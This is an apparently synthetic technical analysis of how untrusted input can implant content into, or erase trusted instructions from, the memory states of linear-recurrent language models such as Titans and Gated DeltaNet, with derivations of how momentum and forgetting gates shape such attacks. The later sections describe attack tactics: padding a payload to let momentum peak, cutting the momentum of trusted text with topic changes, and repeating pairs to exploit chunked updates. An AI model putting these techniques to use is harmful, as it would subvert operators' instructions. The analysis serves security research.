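# How momentum and forgetting gates change attacks on models that write their input into memory

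## How these layers write input into memory, and what an attacker can reach

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and must carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In a transformer, attention layers do this by keeping a separate entry for every past token and comparing each new token with all of them, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear recurrent layers (also known as linear attention) need less computation because they keep a memory of fixed size and rewrite it at every token. This memory state is a matrix, or in some designs a small neural network, and its numbers work as weights, which the layer multiplies by a vector to get its output. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) describes its version as learning to memorize "at test time" because these weights keep changing after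 training, while people use the model.

A deployed model reads web pages, emails and tool outputs as well as its user's words, and all of it goes through the same update rule. So anyone who can put text in front of the model can change some of its working weights. How much the weights change, and for how long, depends largely on momentum, which keeps writing an input into memory after it has passed, and on forgetting gates, which shrink what the memory already holds. As of December 2026, no published attack seems to target the momentum in Titans, so claims about that part come from working through the equations.

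### One write, in two dimensions

The layer uses trained matrices to compute two vectors from each token, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The key is the address, and the value is what the layer stores there. The simplest way to store the pair in a matrix $M$ is to add the outer product $v k^\top$ to $M$. The entry of $v k^\top$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is $v_i k_j$. To read from memory, the layer computes a third vector, the query $q$, and multiplies it by $M$ to get $Mq$. If $q$ equals a stored key of length 1 and all other stored keys are orthogonal to it, the result is the value stored with that key.

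Take a memory that holds one pair, the key $u=(1,0)$ with the value $(3,1)$:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Now a token arrives with key $k=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and value $v=(0,5)$. The memory already returns something at this key, because $k$ overlaps with $u$: $Mk=(1.8,\,0.6)$. Early linear attention ignored this and added the whole of $vk^\top$, after which a read at $k$ would give $(1.8,\,5.6)$, and a second copy of the same token would push it to $(1.8,\,10.6)$. The delta rule, which dates from 1960, writes only the difference between the new value and what the memory returns now:

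$$M_{\text{new}}=M+\beta\,(v-Mk)\,k^\top$$

The writing strength $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. Here the difference is $(-1.8,\,4.4)$, and with $\beta=0.5$ the memory becomes

$$M_{\text{new}}=\begin{pmatrix}2.46&-0.72\\2.32&1.76\end{pmatrix}$$

A read at $k$ now gives $(0.9,\,2.8)$, halfway between the old answer and the new value. With $\beta=1$ it would give $(0,5)$, and a second copy of the token would not change the memory.

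The read at $u$ has also changed, from $(3,1)$ to $(2.46,\,2.32)$, although the new token had a different key. The dot product of the two keys is 0.6, so 60% of the change at $k$ carried over to $u$. A token with key $(0,1)$ would not have changed the read at $u$. Real layers have many more dimensions and so have room for more mutually orthogonal keys, but the number of such keys cannot exceed the number of dimensions. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024) point out in *Gated Delta Networks* that collisions therefore become inevitable once the text has more tokens than the keys have dimensions.

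### Surprise

The delta rule is also one step of gradient descent. Write the memory's squared retrieval error on the current pair, and its gradient with respect to $M$:

$$\ell(M;k,v)=\tfrac12\lVert Mk-v\rVert^2,\qquad \nabla\ell=(Mk-v)\,k^\top$$

Subtracting $\beta$ times this gradient from $M$ gives the delta rule. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni call the gradient "surprise". Their main text omits the factor ½, which doubles the gradient, but halving the step size compensates. Surprise sets both the direction and the size of a write. In the example, its norm is about 4.75. A token with the same key and the value $(1.8,\,0.6)$ would have had zero surprise.

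*Titans + MIRAS* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni, 2025), a plain-language account for Google, gives the example of a banana peel turning up in a financial report, which has high surprise, so the model should store it. The word "cat" has low surprise when the memory already leads the model to expect an animal word, so the model can skip it. This picture is fair, but it needs two corrections that matter for attacks. First, the update has no surprise threshold, so even low-surprise tokens write a little. Second, surprise measures the error of one layer's memory on one key, not how odd the text looks to a reader. A fluent, boring sentence can produce a large gradient if it assigns a new value to a key the memory has already learned.

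### The two update rules in one notation

Titans does not add the surprise to the memory directly. It first adds it to a momentum buffer $S$, a running sum of past surprises, and then adds the buffer to the memory:

$$S_t=\eta_t\,S_{t-1}-\theta_t\,\nabla\ell(M_{t-1};k_t,v_t)$$

$$M_t=r_t\,M_{t-1}+S_t$$

The momentum factor $\eta_t$ is the share of the buffer kept from one token to the next, and $\theta_t$ is the step size. The retention $r_t$ is the share of the memory kept at token $t$. Because the whole buffer is added to the memory at every step, the surprise from one token keeps changing the memory for some time after that token.

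Gated DeltaNet, the design of Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, has a forgetting gate and no buffer:

$$M_t=r_t\,M_{t-1}+\beta_t\,\bigl(v_t-r_t\,M_{t-1}k_t\bigr)\,k_t^\top$$

The original papers use $\alpha$ in opposite senses and $S$ for different objects, so they are easy to misread side by side.

| Quantity | Symbol | In Titans | In Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory state | $M$ | $\mathcal{M}$ | $S$ |
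| Retention | $r$ | $1-\alpha$ | $\alpha$ |
| Size of the write | $\theta$ or $\beta$ | $\theta$ | $\beta$ |
| Momentum buffer | $S$ | $S$ | none |
| Momentum factor | $\eta$ | $\eta$ | none |

An $\alpha$ of 0.99 wipes almost everything in Titans and keeps almost everything in Gated DeltaNet.

With a matrix memory and a momentum factor of zero, the Titans rule is nearly the same as Gated DeltaNet. Behrouz and colleagues state that it becomes Gated DeltaNet, but the two rules measure error against different memories. Gated DeltaNet uses the memory after decay, which *Linear Attention Architectures* (Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) makes explicit by writing several such layers in a common form. The Titans equation uses the memory before decay. At a retention of 0.9, this hardly matters in the example above, where a read at $u$ gives $(2.21,\,2.24)$ under Gated DeltaNet and $(2.16,\,2.22)$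 under Titans. At a retention of zero, Gated DeltaNet holds only the new pair, and a read at $k$ gives $(0,\,2.5)$. The Titans formula gives $(-0.9,\,2.2)$ because it still subtracts the old answer from a memory that no longer contains it. A retention of zero also doesn't affect the buffer, which has its own factor. Taken literally, then, the Titans equations leave some traces of earlier content after "clearing the memory".

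Titans also departs from its token-by-token equations for speed. It splits the text into chunks and computes every surprise in a chunk against the memory as it stood when the chunk began. Suppose an attacker repeats one pair four times within a chunk, with a step size of 0.5, full retention and no momentum. Token by token, each copy would halve the remaining error, and the four copies would remove 94% of the original error. With chunking, each copy writes half of the original error, so the four copies write twice the error and the memory overshoots the target by as much as it first fell short. This overshoot is derived rather than observed, and ordinary text probably doesn't cause it, because training sets the step sizes with chunking already in place. Gated DeltaNet also works in chunks, but its algorithm reproduces the token-by-token result exactly.

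Later designs make the gates finer. *Kimi Linear* (Du, 2025) presents Kimi Delta Attention as an extension of Gated DeltaNet that replaces the single retention number with one per key dimension, so a token can decay some addresses and preserve others. Gated DeltaNet-2, as described by Cerruti and colleagues, also has separate gates for how much old content to remove at the current key and how much of the new value to write, where earlier designs use a single $\beta$ for both.

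### Who sets the gates

The layer computes $r_t$, $\eta_t$, $\theta_t$ and $\beta_t$ for each token from that token's own vector, using projections learned in training. Behrouz and colleagues intend this to let a token that starts a new topic push the momentum factor towards zero, so that the layer stops writing the old topic's surprise to memory. A token after which the past is irrelevant can likewise push retention towards zero. Yang and colleagues describe the same use when they say that Gated DeltaNet can promptly clear its memory.

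Whoever supplies a token also supplies the gate's input. Yang and colleagues note that modern forget gates, unlike those of the older LSTM networks, depend only on the input and not on the previous memory state. This lets the model process a whole sequence in parallel, but it also means that the gate's output does not depend on what the memory holds. If a token's vector produces a retention of 0.2, the layer keeps 20% of its memory, whether that memory holds filler or the operator's instructions.

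An attacker's control over the gates is still indirect. Attackers choose words, and the trained projections turn those words into gate values, so an attacker can only reach values that some text produces. The same text has to pass through dozens of layers, each with its own projections. Above the first layer, a token's vector already mixes in information from earlier tokens, which may include a system prompt the attacker has never seen. In one variant of Titans, the memory receives the output of an attention layer rather than the raw input, which adds another step between the attacker's words and the write. How much all this hinders an attack has to be tested, because it can't be determined from the equations alone.

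### The threat model

Suppose an attacker controls only one span of text, such as a paragraph on a web page that an agent visits or one of several documents that the model has to summarise. Trusted text, usually including the operator's instructions, comes before the span, and other text comes after it, ending in a question or a task. The attacker cannot change the trained weights. In Titans, for example, the matrices that produce keys, values and queries stay fixed in use, as do the persistent memory vectors that hold knowledge about the task. Only the memory state and the momentum buffer change. If the model is open-weight, however, the attacker can download the weights and compute in advance which keys, values and gates a candidate text produces.

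Such an attacker may want to add something to memory or remove something from it. An implant is content that the attacker's text has written into the memory state. An erasure attack makes the memory lose what it stored earlier, either by triggering the forgetting gate or by feeding in a large volume of text.

Memory-write exposure covers both: it is how far untrusted input can change later readouts, by what it adds to memory and by what it removes. For Gated DeltaNet the two effects separate cleanly. Define the matrix $A_t=r_t\,(I-\beta_t k_t k_t^\top)$, so that each update reads $M_t=M_{t-1}A_t+\beta_t v_t k_t^\top$. Let $M_0$ be the memory just before the attacker's span, let the span have $m$ tokens, and let the model read with query $q$ after $n$ further tokens. Unrolling the update gives

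$$M_{m+n}\,q=M_0A_1\cdots A_{m+n}\,q+\sum_{i=1}^{m}\beta_i v_i k_i^\top A_{i+1}\cdots A_{m+n}\,q+(\text{later writes})$$

The size of the middle term is the influence of the attacker's write $n$ tokens later. The other quantity is the share of earlier content that survives the span. For something stored at a key $u$, it is

$$\frac{\lVert M_0A_1\cdots A_m\,u\rVert}{\lVert M_0\,u\rVert}$$

The two-dimensional example contains both. Suppose the second token is the attacker's, a span of length one, and the memory is read immediately afterward at the trusted key $u$. The result $(2.46,\,2.32)$ is the sum of $(2.46,\,0.82)$, which is 82% of the original $(3,1)$, and $(0,\,1.5)$, which the attacker added. Lowering the retention at that token from 1 to 0.9 reduces the surviving share to 74% but leaves the attacker's part at $(0,\,1.5)$, because the gate shrinks everything written earlier before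 the new write is added.

After the attacker's span ends, the gates of the next $n$ tokens act on the attacker's content. These tokens come from the user, from other documents or from the model itself. A lasting implant needs them to have high retention and keys that do not overlap with its own, and the attacker has little control over either. Erasure does not depend on later tokens, because the damage is complete when the span ends.

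If a trusted key has no overlap with any of the attacker's keys, the delta-rule part of $A_t$ leaves its entry unchanged, and the surviving share is the product of the retentions over the span. The forgetting gate can therefore damage every entry with a single token, whatever the entries' keys. The delta rule alone damages only entries whose keys overlap with the attacker's. An attacker who does not know the trusted keys can still damage their entries this way, but needs many tokens to be sure of it. With $\beta=1$, the attacker could erase everything the memory held before by writing once to each key in a full orthogonal set, which takes as many tokens as the keys have dimensions.

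The formula treats the token vectors as given, but in a full model the attacker's text also changes the vectors that later tokens bring to deeper layers, and therefore later keys and gates. In Titans, the same kind of split works for a matrix memory if the memory and the buffer are tracked together, because the attacker's text affects both. The split fails for the deeper memories that Behrouz and colleagues prefer, because these are small nonlinear neural networks. Measuring exposure in those memories requires comparing two runs, one with the attacker's span and one with harmless text of the same length in its place.

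### Neither poisoned training data nor an agent's notes

Attacking a model through its memory writes resembles data poisoning, a better-known attack in which the attacker plants examples in the training set. Poisoning takes time and access to the training data, and the altered weights affect every user until someone retrains the model. A memory write happens while the model reads its input and changes only the state for that context.

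The other related attack targets the notes that an AI agent keeps for itself, as text files or database entries that it reads back in later sessions. An operator can open those notes, search for a suspicious line and delete it. A memory state, by contrast, is one matrix per layer and head (or one small network), in which every token's contribution is mixed with all the others. No row or column holds only the attacker's contribution, so the operator has no separate entry to delete.

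### How long the state lives

The state normally lasts for one context. It starts from a fixed value when the model begins to read and disappears when the conversation or task ends. This limits how long an attack can last, but an agent may work for hours inside one context, and Behrouz and colleagues report that Titans can handle more than two million tokens.

An operator may save the state after the model reads a long shared document and reload it for later requests, to avoid processing the document again. Any implant or erasure from the document then carries over to those requests. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) shows that a saved state can steer a model without the text that produced it. The paper tests two hybrid models, which mix recurrent layers with attention layers. Qwen3.5-4B uses Gated DeltaNet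 layers, and Falcon-H1-3B uses Mamba, a recurrent layer with a forgetting gate but no delta rule. Each model read a short context, such as an instruction to answer only in French. The researchers then discarded the attention layers' entries, kept only the recurrent state, and asked a question in another language. The models still followed the language instruction at 70–80% of their normal rate. When the researchers instead kept the attention entries and reset the recurrent state, the rate fell to about 1%. Exact lookup of stored items showed the opposite pattern and did not survive in the recurrent state at all.

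That experiment used short, harmless contexts, so it does not measure an attack. But it shows that a text deleted from the record can still affect which instructions the model follows, which is what an attacker would most like to change.

### Which models have such layers

Several released models now use these layers. Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, released the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026 and those of K3.1 Pro on November 4. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka counts 93 layers in the text part of each model, 69 of them Kimi Delta Attention. K3.1 Pro kept all 69 and changed the other 24, which are attention layers. GLM-5.3-Flash, with 320 billion parameters, has 34 Kimi Delta Attention layers and 11 attention layers, according to Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family repeats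 a group of three Gated DeltaNet layers and one attention layer. The 397-billion-parameter version repeats the group 15 times, so 45 of its 60 layers are Gated DeltaNet, according to Raschka's *hybrid attention*. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* reports that Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model built for open research, also uses Gated DeltaNet, while the Granite and Nemotron models use Mamba layers.

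All of these are hybrids, and none of the layers named here has a momentum buffer. Forgetting gates are part of the attack surface of some of the largest open models today. The Titans models that Behrouz and colleagues trained, which do use momentum, had at most 760 million parameters. Momentum would become part of the attack surface of the largest models if a developer scaled up a design like Titans.

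## Momentum: how a write continues after the tokens that caused it

In Titans, the momentum buffer can keep writing an attacker's input to memory while the model reads later tokens, whereas in Gated DeltaNet each token writes to memory only once.

### One surprising token, then ordinary text

Suppose the buffer is empty when a surprising token arrives. Write $G=(v-Mk)\,k^\top$ for the negative of its gradient, which is the direction that reduces the error. The token puts $\theta G$ into the buffer, and the layer adds that to the memory. Now hold the gates constant and let the following tokens add no surprise. After one more token the buffer holds $\eta\theta G$, and the memory holds what remains of the first write plus this second one. After $n$ tokens the memory has received $n+1$ instalments, and each has decayed since it arrived:

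$$\theta\,(r^n+r^{n-1}\eta+\dots+\eta^n)\,G=\theta\,\frac{r^{n+1}-\eta^{n+1}}{r-\eta}\,G$$

If $r$ and $\eta$ are equal, the fraction becomes $(n+1)\,r^n$. The formula and the figures below are calculated from the update equations, not measured. The figures use a retention of 0.99 and a momentum factor of 0.9.

| Tokens since the surprise | Share left in the buffer | Weight in memory (first write = 1) |
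|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.89 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 5.04 |
| 24 | 0.08 | 7.84 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 6.60 |
| 100 | below 0.001 | 4.03 |
| 239 | below 0.001 | 1.00 |

The weight peaks 24 tokens after the surprise, at about 7.8 times the first write, and returns to its initial value at about token 239. An operator who compared the memory just before and just after the attacker's token would see only 13% of the peak, unless they also inspected the buffer.

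The effect of the 7.8 factor on a readout depends on the step size. If the memory previously returned nothing at the attacker's key, a step size of 0.1 stores 10% of the value at first and 78% at the peak. A step size of 0.5 would store 3.9 times the value at the peak. A model trained with momentum may well learn smaller steps, which would reduce all of these amounts.

The two gate values are illustrative and do not come from a trained model. For *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) found no public code and had to rebuild Titans from its description, so outsiders could not simply look up the real values. The curve is sensitive to these values. With the same retention and a momentum factor of 0.5, the weight peaks at 1.9 after five tokens. With a retention of 0.999 and a momentum factor of 0.99, it peaks at 78 after about 254 tokens. Swapping $r$ and $\eta$ leaves the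 formula unchanged, so the weight can still peak late in a memory that forgets quickly if its buffer empties slowly.

With full retention, the weight is $(1-\eta^{n+1})/(1-\eta)$, which never falls and approaches 10 for a momentum factor of 0.9. *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (2026) derives this case for ordinary network training and uses it to avoid keeping a buffer. Its method stores each key–value pair with its creation time and multiplies the value by the age-dependent coefficient whenever the network reads it. Momentum therefore increases the coefficient over time without changing the stored pair.

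*Nested Learning* (2025), a later paper from the Titans group, calculates that at a momentum factor of 0.9, roughly the last six gradients supply half of the buffer's weight and the last 43 supply 99%. (These counts leave out the current gradient.) The paper treats this as a weakness because the buffer holds so little of the past. But it does not much reduce how long an implant lasts. By the time the buffer has lost the attacker's surprise, the memory has received nearly all of it. After that, only retention and later corrections reduce it.

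### When later tokens do not correct the write

The formula assumes that no later token corrects the attacker's write. A later token can correct it only if its key overlaps with the attacker's, because the error at that key then includes the implant's effect and the layer writes to reduce it. Tokens with orthogonal keys do not change the implant, however surprising their content is. Reading does not correct it either, since queries do not change the memory.

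The two-dimensional memory from before shows what can happen in the meantime. It holds the value $(3,1)$ at the trusted key $u=(1,0)$, and the attacker's token again has key $k=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and value $(0,5)$. Let the step size be 0.1, the momentum factor 0.9 and the retention 1. Every later token has key $(0.8,\,-0.6)$, which is orthogonal to $k$, and value $(2.4,\,0.8)$. The memory already returns this value for that key, so these tokens have zero surprise.

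| | Read at the attacker's key | Read at the trusted key |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | (1.80, 0.60) | (3.00, 1.00) |
| Right after the attacker's token | (1.62, 1.04) | (2.89, 1.26) |
| Six harmless tokens later | (0.86, 2.90) | (2.44, 2.38) |
| In the long run | (0, 5) | (1.92, 3.64) |

The attacker's token barely moved the trusted entry. Most of the damage came while the model read later tokens that produced no new writes. If one of those tokens had repeated the trusted pair, its surprise would have pushed the entry back towards $(3,1)$. But the momentum buffer would have carried that correction forward too, which can make the memory oscillate.

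### What the buffer carries, and why Titans has one

Behrouz and colleagues added momentum because relying on surprise alone can leave the gradient very small after several surprising steps, so that the layer stores little of what comes next. In their account for Google, they say that momentum lets the model capture relevant later information even when it is not surprising itself. They compare this with human memory, in which a surprising event holds a person's attention long enough for them to remember the whole episode.

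The update equation does not do this directly. Unrolled, and leaving out whatever the buffer held at the start, it is a sum over past gradients:

$$S_t=-\sum_{i\le t}\theta_i\,(\eta_{i+1}\cdots\eta_t)\,\nabla\ell_i$$

Each gradient is the error at token $i$ multiplied by that token's key. *Activation-Keyed Momentum* (2026), which studies momentum in ordinary training, describes the momentum buffer of any linear layer in the same way, as an associative memory of past pairs in which the layer's input is the key and the error is the value. A token with zero surprise adds no pair to the buffer, and its gates can only change how much of the older pairs survives. So during the harmless text after an attack, the layer still writes the attacker's key and error from the buffer, and the harmless text gets no extra storage from having followed a surprise.

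A surprising token could indirectly help the layer store nearby tokens. Its carried write keeps changing what the memory returns at overlapping keys, which may cause an error at a later token with a similar key, and the layer then writes that token too. But this second write corrects an error that the carried write caused, and it is weak where the keys hardly overlap.

Other parts of Titans mix neighbouring tokens more directly. A short convolution after the key, value and query projections blends each token's vector with those of the tokens just before it. The key and value of the first harmless token after an attack therefore contain some of the attacker's text, and its gradient may be large for that reason. This links a surprise to what follows it, as the rationale requires, but only across the width of the convolution. The attacker's influence on new writes therefore extends slightly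 past the end of the attacker's span. In the variant that feeds attention outputs to the memory, the mixing can reach across a whole segment. In both cases, the mixing happens before the layer computes the gradient, and momentum then carries the mixed key-value pair forward like any other.

A deep memory complicates the analysis but doesn't change what the buffer contains. In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) prove that when a memory network's last layer is linear and has no bias term, momentum only multiplies each past token's own contribution by a number, the sum of the momentum products since that token. Elsewhere they describe momentum as mixing several past contributions into one value, but their formula doesn't do this. Their theorem leaves out forgetting gates. Adding a single retention number changes the multiplier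 to the kind derived above and still leaves every pair separate.

The lower layers of a deep memory turn keys and queries into features, and the carried gradients keep modifying those layers as well. A later query may therefore produce different features than it would have right after the attack. This could weaken an implant or spread its effect to queries the attacker never targeted, and the algebra does not determine which. Liu and colleagues expect their theorems to cover Titans but did not test this. Their experiments on LaCT, a related design, also give reason not to treat a deep memory as a lookup table. They retrained LaCT with the sign of every memory update reversed, so that each write made the stored associations worse, and the model predicted text about as well as before. An implant in such a model would still persist as the coefficient describes, but the memory might not return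 the attacker's value when queried with the attacker's key.

When Behrouz and colleagues removed components of Titans one at a time, removing momentum lowered accuracy on long-context tasks from 92.7% to 87.1%, while removing the convolution lowered it by 2.4 points. After Liu and colleagues had reduced LaCT to a single linear layer, removing momentum slightly improved its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 16.12 to 15.97. These results don't show why momentum helped in Titans. The gain could come from larger and longer writes of the surprising pairs, without any extra storage of the tokens that follow.

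### Who can cut the carry-over

Because each token sets its own momentum factor, a single change of topic can empty the momentum buffer. If the change comes immediately after the attacker's surprise, the weight in the example never exceeds the first write. If it comes seven tokens later, the memory already holds 5.0 times the first write, and emptying the buffer prevents further growth but doesn't remove what is already stored.

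The tokens after the attacker's span therefore determine how much of the unfinished write goes through. The attacker has little control over them, but can place the payload early in the span and follow it with about two dozen tokens on the same topic. If the added tokens keep the momentum factor near 0.9, the write peaks before any token outside the span can interrupt it.

An attacker could also cut the momentum of trusted text. Suppose an operator's instruction ends with a surprising token, six ordinary tokens follow, and then the attacker's span opens with an abrupt change of topic that sends the momentum factor to zero. The trusted write is then at 4.2 when it would otherwise have reached 7.8. The attacker has stopped the layer from finishing the write without erasing anything already written. Both tactics come from the equations and depend on trained gates responding to topic changes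 as intended.

With varying gates the weight needs a more general formula. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MDN*, derive one for Momentum DeltaNet, which adds a momentum buffer to Gated DeltaNet. In the notation used here, the weight at token $t$ of a surprise from token $i$ is

$$\gamma_{t,i}=\sum_{j=i}^{t}\beta_j\,\Bigl(\prod_{s=i+1}^{j}\eta_s\Bigr)\Bigl(\prod_{s=j+1}^{t}r_s\Bigr)$$

Each term is one instalment. At token $j$, the first product is the share of the old surprise still in the buffer, $\beta_j$ is the fraction of the buffer that the layer adds to memory, and the second product is the share of that instalment still in memory at token $t$. For Titans, set every $\beta_j$ to 1 and multiply the sum by $\theta_i$. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) arrives at the same coefficient for a rule of the Titans form. (Huang and colleagues write the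 momentum factor as $\mu$ and use $\eta$ for a separate scale on each new surprise, which the formula above leaves out.)

A momentum factor of zero at any later token would stop an attack's writes from that token onward. Momentum DeltaNet prevents the factor from reaching zero by imposing a minimum, which Huang and colleagues added because training diverged without one. Their text gives a default minimum of $e^{-1}$, about 0.37, but their ablation table lists $e^{-2}$, about 0.14, for the reported model. Even if every token after an attack has the minimum factor, the buffer keeps writing the attack into memory. With full retention and a constant $\beta$, these later writes add up to 58% of the first write at the higher minimum and 16% at the lower one.

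In Momentum DeltaNet, the gate $\beta_j$ lets a later token hold back the buffer's content, which Titans cannot do. The gate and retention also cannot add up to more than 1. At a retention of 0.99, $\beta$ is therefore at most 0.01, which reduces the peak weight from 7.8 to at most 0.08. The scale on new surprise can at most double that. The Titans figures are therefore a poor guide to the size of an implant in Momentum DeltaNet, although the delay before the peak is the same when the gates are constant.

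Huang and colleagues also measured how much the memory changes at each token while the model generates text. At most steps, it changed more in Momentum DeltaNet than in Gated DeltaNet. Continued writing from the momentum buffer would produce this difference, but the measurement does not separate changes caused by earlier tokens from changes caused by the current one.

### Surprise measured against an old memory

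Because Titans measures surprise against the memory at the start of a chunk, the overshoot from repeated text grows with the number of copies, even without momentum. Suppose an attacker repeats one key-value pair 16 times in a chunk, the step size is 0.1, nothing decays, and the memory initially returns zero for that key. If the memory updated after every token, each copy would remove 10% of the remaining error, and the memory would end up returning $1-0.9^{16}$, or 0.81, of the target value. Titans computes all 16 updates from the original error, so each adds 0.1 of the target and the memory ends up returning 1.6 times the target.

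These numbers assume the loss is half the squared error. Without the factor ½ and with the same step size, the memory would store 3.2 times the target when it processes the tokens as a chunk and 0.97 times the target when it processes them one at a time.

The next chunk's updates do take the overshoot into account. Sixteen more copies would bring the memory down from 1.6 to 0.64 times the target. In general, $b$ copies in a chunk multiply the error by $1-\theta b$, so if $\theta b$ exceeds 2, each further chunk of copies makes the error larger. At a step size of 0.1, this takes more than 20 copies per chunk. *TNT* (Li, Behrouz and colleagues, 2025) reports that memories of this kind usually work with chunks of 16 to 64 tokens. Its own design adds a global memory with chunks of 2,048 tokens or more. If copies fill a 2,048-token chunk, the error grows once the step size exceeds about 0.001.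 Training may well have taught the gates to give repeated tokens small steps, so the danger is text that repeats a key and value in a way the gates don't detect.

Momentum compounds the error. With a momentum factor of 0.9 and everything else as before, the 16 copies put 8.7 times the target into memory by the end of the chunk. The momentum buffer then holds enough to add another 7.3 times the target if the key never appears again.

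Momentum does not require stale surprise. Huang and colleagues solve for all the errors in a chunk together, so their chunked algorithm gives the same result as the token-by-token rule. Li and colleagues trained a Titans model with 550 million parameters on chunks of 64 tokens, then tried other chunk sizes, and it predicted text best at 64. Running a trained Titans model with smaller chunks to reduce stale surprise therefore lowers quality unless the operator also fine-tunes the model. Di Nepi and colleagues also blame chunking for the cases in which their version of Titans failed to beat established baselines.

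Chunking can also change when a write becomes readable. LaCT and E²-TTT, the design in *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training*, answer every query in a chunk from the memory at the chunk's start. An implant therefore has no effect through the memory until the next chunk begins, and then every token in that chunk reads it at the same strength. In E²-TTT, that strength depends on the position of the attacker's token in its chunk. With 512-token chunks and the gate values from the first example, a surprise 24 tokens before the end of a chunk enters the next one at 7.8 times its first write, while a surprise at the very start enters at 0.06 times.

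LaCT averages the momentum factors over each chunk and updates the buffer once per chunk, so a factor of zero at a change of context barely reduces the momentum. If the average is 0.9, one such token among 512 lowers it by less than 0.002. The momentum also carries a write across chunks instead of tokens. At that average, half of the eventual write would arrive only after six further chunks, or about 3,000 tokens, though LaCT also rescales its gradients and weights, which would change these sizes. Behrouz and colleagues used separate gates for each token in their experiments, but they suggest sharing gates across a chunk to train larger models faster. A Titans model built that way could no longer stop an attacker's write at the exact token where the topic changes.

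## Does momentum enlarge an attack or smooth it out?

The Titans equations fit two descriptions of momentum, as an amplifier of attacks and as a smoother of them. A late peak of 7.8 times the first write suggests amplification, while people who train neural networks usually describe momentum as an average over recent gradients that dampens any unusual one. The descriptions differ only in what stays fixed when a designer adds a momentum buffer to a layer that had none.

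### The same step or the same total

If the step size $\theta$ stays fixed, momentum enlarges the write. With full retention, the total weight of a surprise rises from $\theta$ towards $\theta/(1-\eta)$, which is ten times $\theta$ when the momentum factor $\eta$ is 0.9.

The designer could instead shrink the step to $(1-\eta)\,\theta$. The total then stays at $\theta$, and momentum only spreads it over time. Wang, Malladi and colleagues (2023), in *The Marginal Value of Momentum for Small Learning Rate SGD*, put momentum into this form before comparing it with plain gradient descent. With the same gate values as before, the weight of one surprise in memory is:

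| Tokens after the surprise | No momentum, step 1 | Momentum 0.9, step 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 24 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

After 24 tokens the implant is almost equally strong in both layers. From then on it is about 10% stronger in the layer with momentum, because momentum spreads the write over time and the later parts have had less time to decay. So when the total written is the same, momentum weakens an attack placed right before the question and makes little difference to one placed a few dozen tokens earlier.

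### What a trained model probably does

Training adjusts $\theta$ and $\eta$ together to make the model predict text well. If a plain layer does best by writing about half of each error, a layer with the same step and a momentum factor of 0.9 would write several times the error in total. Training should therefore reduce the step, so the equal-total comparison is the better guess for ordinary text.

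Theory about ordinary training suggests the same. Yuan, Ying and Sayed (2016) proved in *On the Influence of Momentum Acceleration on Online Learning* that when a learner takes small constant steps on a stream of data, momentum behaves at every point in the stream like plain gradient descent with a step of $\theta/(1-\eta)$. Wang and colleagues reached a similar result for small learning rates. They also found that momentum helped little in training image classifiers with small or medium batches and in fine-tuning language models.

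Two of the conditions behind these results are doubtful for a memory under attack. The results require small steps, but a memory that has to store a fact from a single mention must write a large share of the error. Yuan and colleagues also assume that the errors in the gradient average to zero, and an attacker has no reason to choose inputs that meet this condition.

The gates also vary from token to token, so training can keep the total write reasonable for typical text without limiting the worst combinations, such as a token with an unusually large step followed by a passage with momentum factors near 1. An attacker who can download the weights would search for such combinations. Adversarial text may therefore get a larger total write than ordinary text, and the Titans equations don't cap it.

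Momentum DeltaNet does have a cap. Its write gate $\beta$ cannot exceed $1-r$, and momentum factors cannot exceed 1, so the weight $\gamma_{t,i}$ of a surprise from token $i$ satisfies

$$\gamma_{t,i}\;\le\;\sum_{j=i}^{t}(1-r_j)\prod_{s=j+1}^{t}r_s\;=\;1-\prod_{s=i}^{t}r_s\;<\;1$$

This bound is derived here from the published gate limits and holds for any sequence of gate values. A single surprise therefore never enters memory at more than twice its full size, whatever text surrounds it, even with the separate scale on new surprise.

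Huang and colleagues report good benchmark results with these limits in place. They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens:

| Model | Eight commonsense tasks | Six retrieval tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum DeltaNet | 58.8% | 36.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 57.4% | 32.8% |
| Transformer | 58.0% | 40.6% |

In smaller models with 400 million parameters, removing momentum cut retrieval from 26.8% to 20.1%, while the commonsense average barely changed. That is below the 22.9% scored by Gated DeltaNet, which also has no momentum. One likely reason is the cap on $\beta$. Huang and colleagues changed one component at a time, so the model without momentum probably kept that cap and lost most of its total write when they removed the momentum buffer. If so, the ablation compares models at equal step sizes, and the drop overstates the effect of momentum when total writes are equal.

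Momentum's advantage nearly vanished in hybrid models. With one attention layer for every three recurrent layers, retrieval was 33.8% with momentum and 33.4% with Gated DeltaNet. This evidence from small models gives developers of large hybrids only a weak reason to add momentum.

### Which surprises cancel

Two surprises cancel in the buffer only if they push the same key in opposite directions. Suppose every token pushes one key with the same strength and the momentum factor $\eta$ is 0.9. If all the pushes have the same sign, the buffer grows to $\theta/(1-\eta)$, or $10\,\theta$. If they alternate in sign, its size settles at $\theta/(1+\eta)$, about $0.53\,\theta$. The buffer is therefore 19 times larger for consistent pushes than for alternating ones, whereas without momentum the updates would be the same size in both cases.

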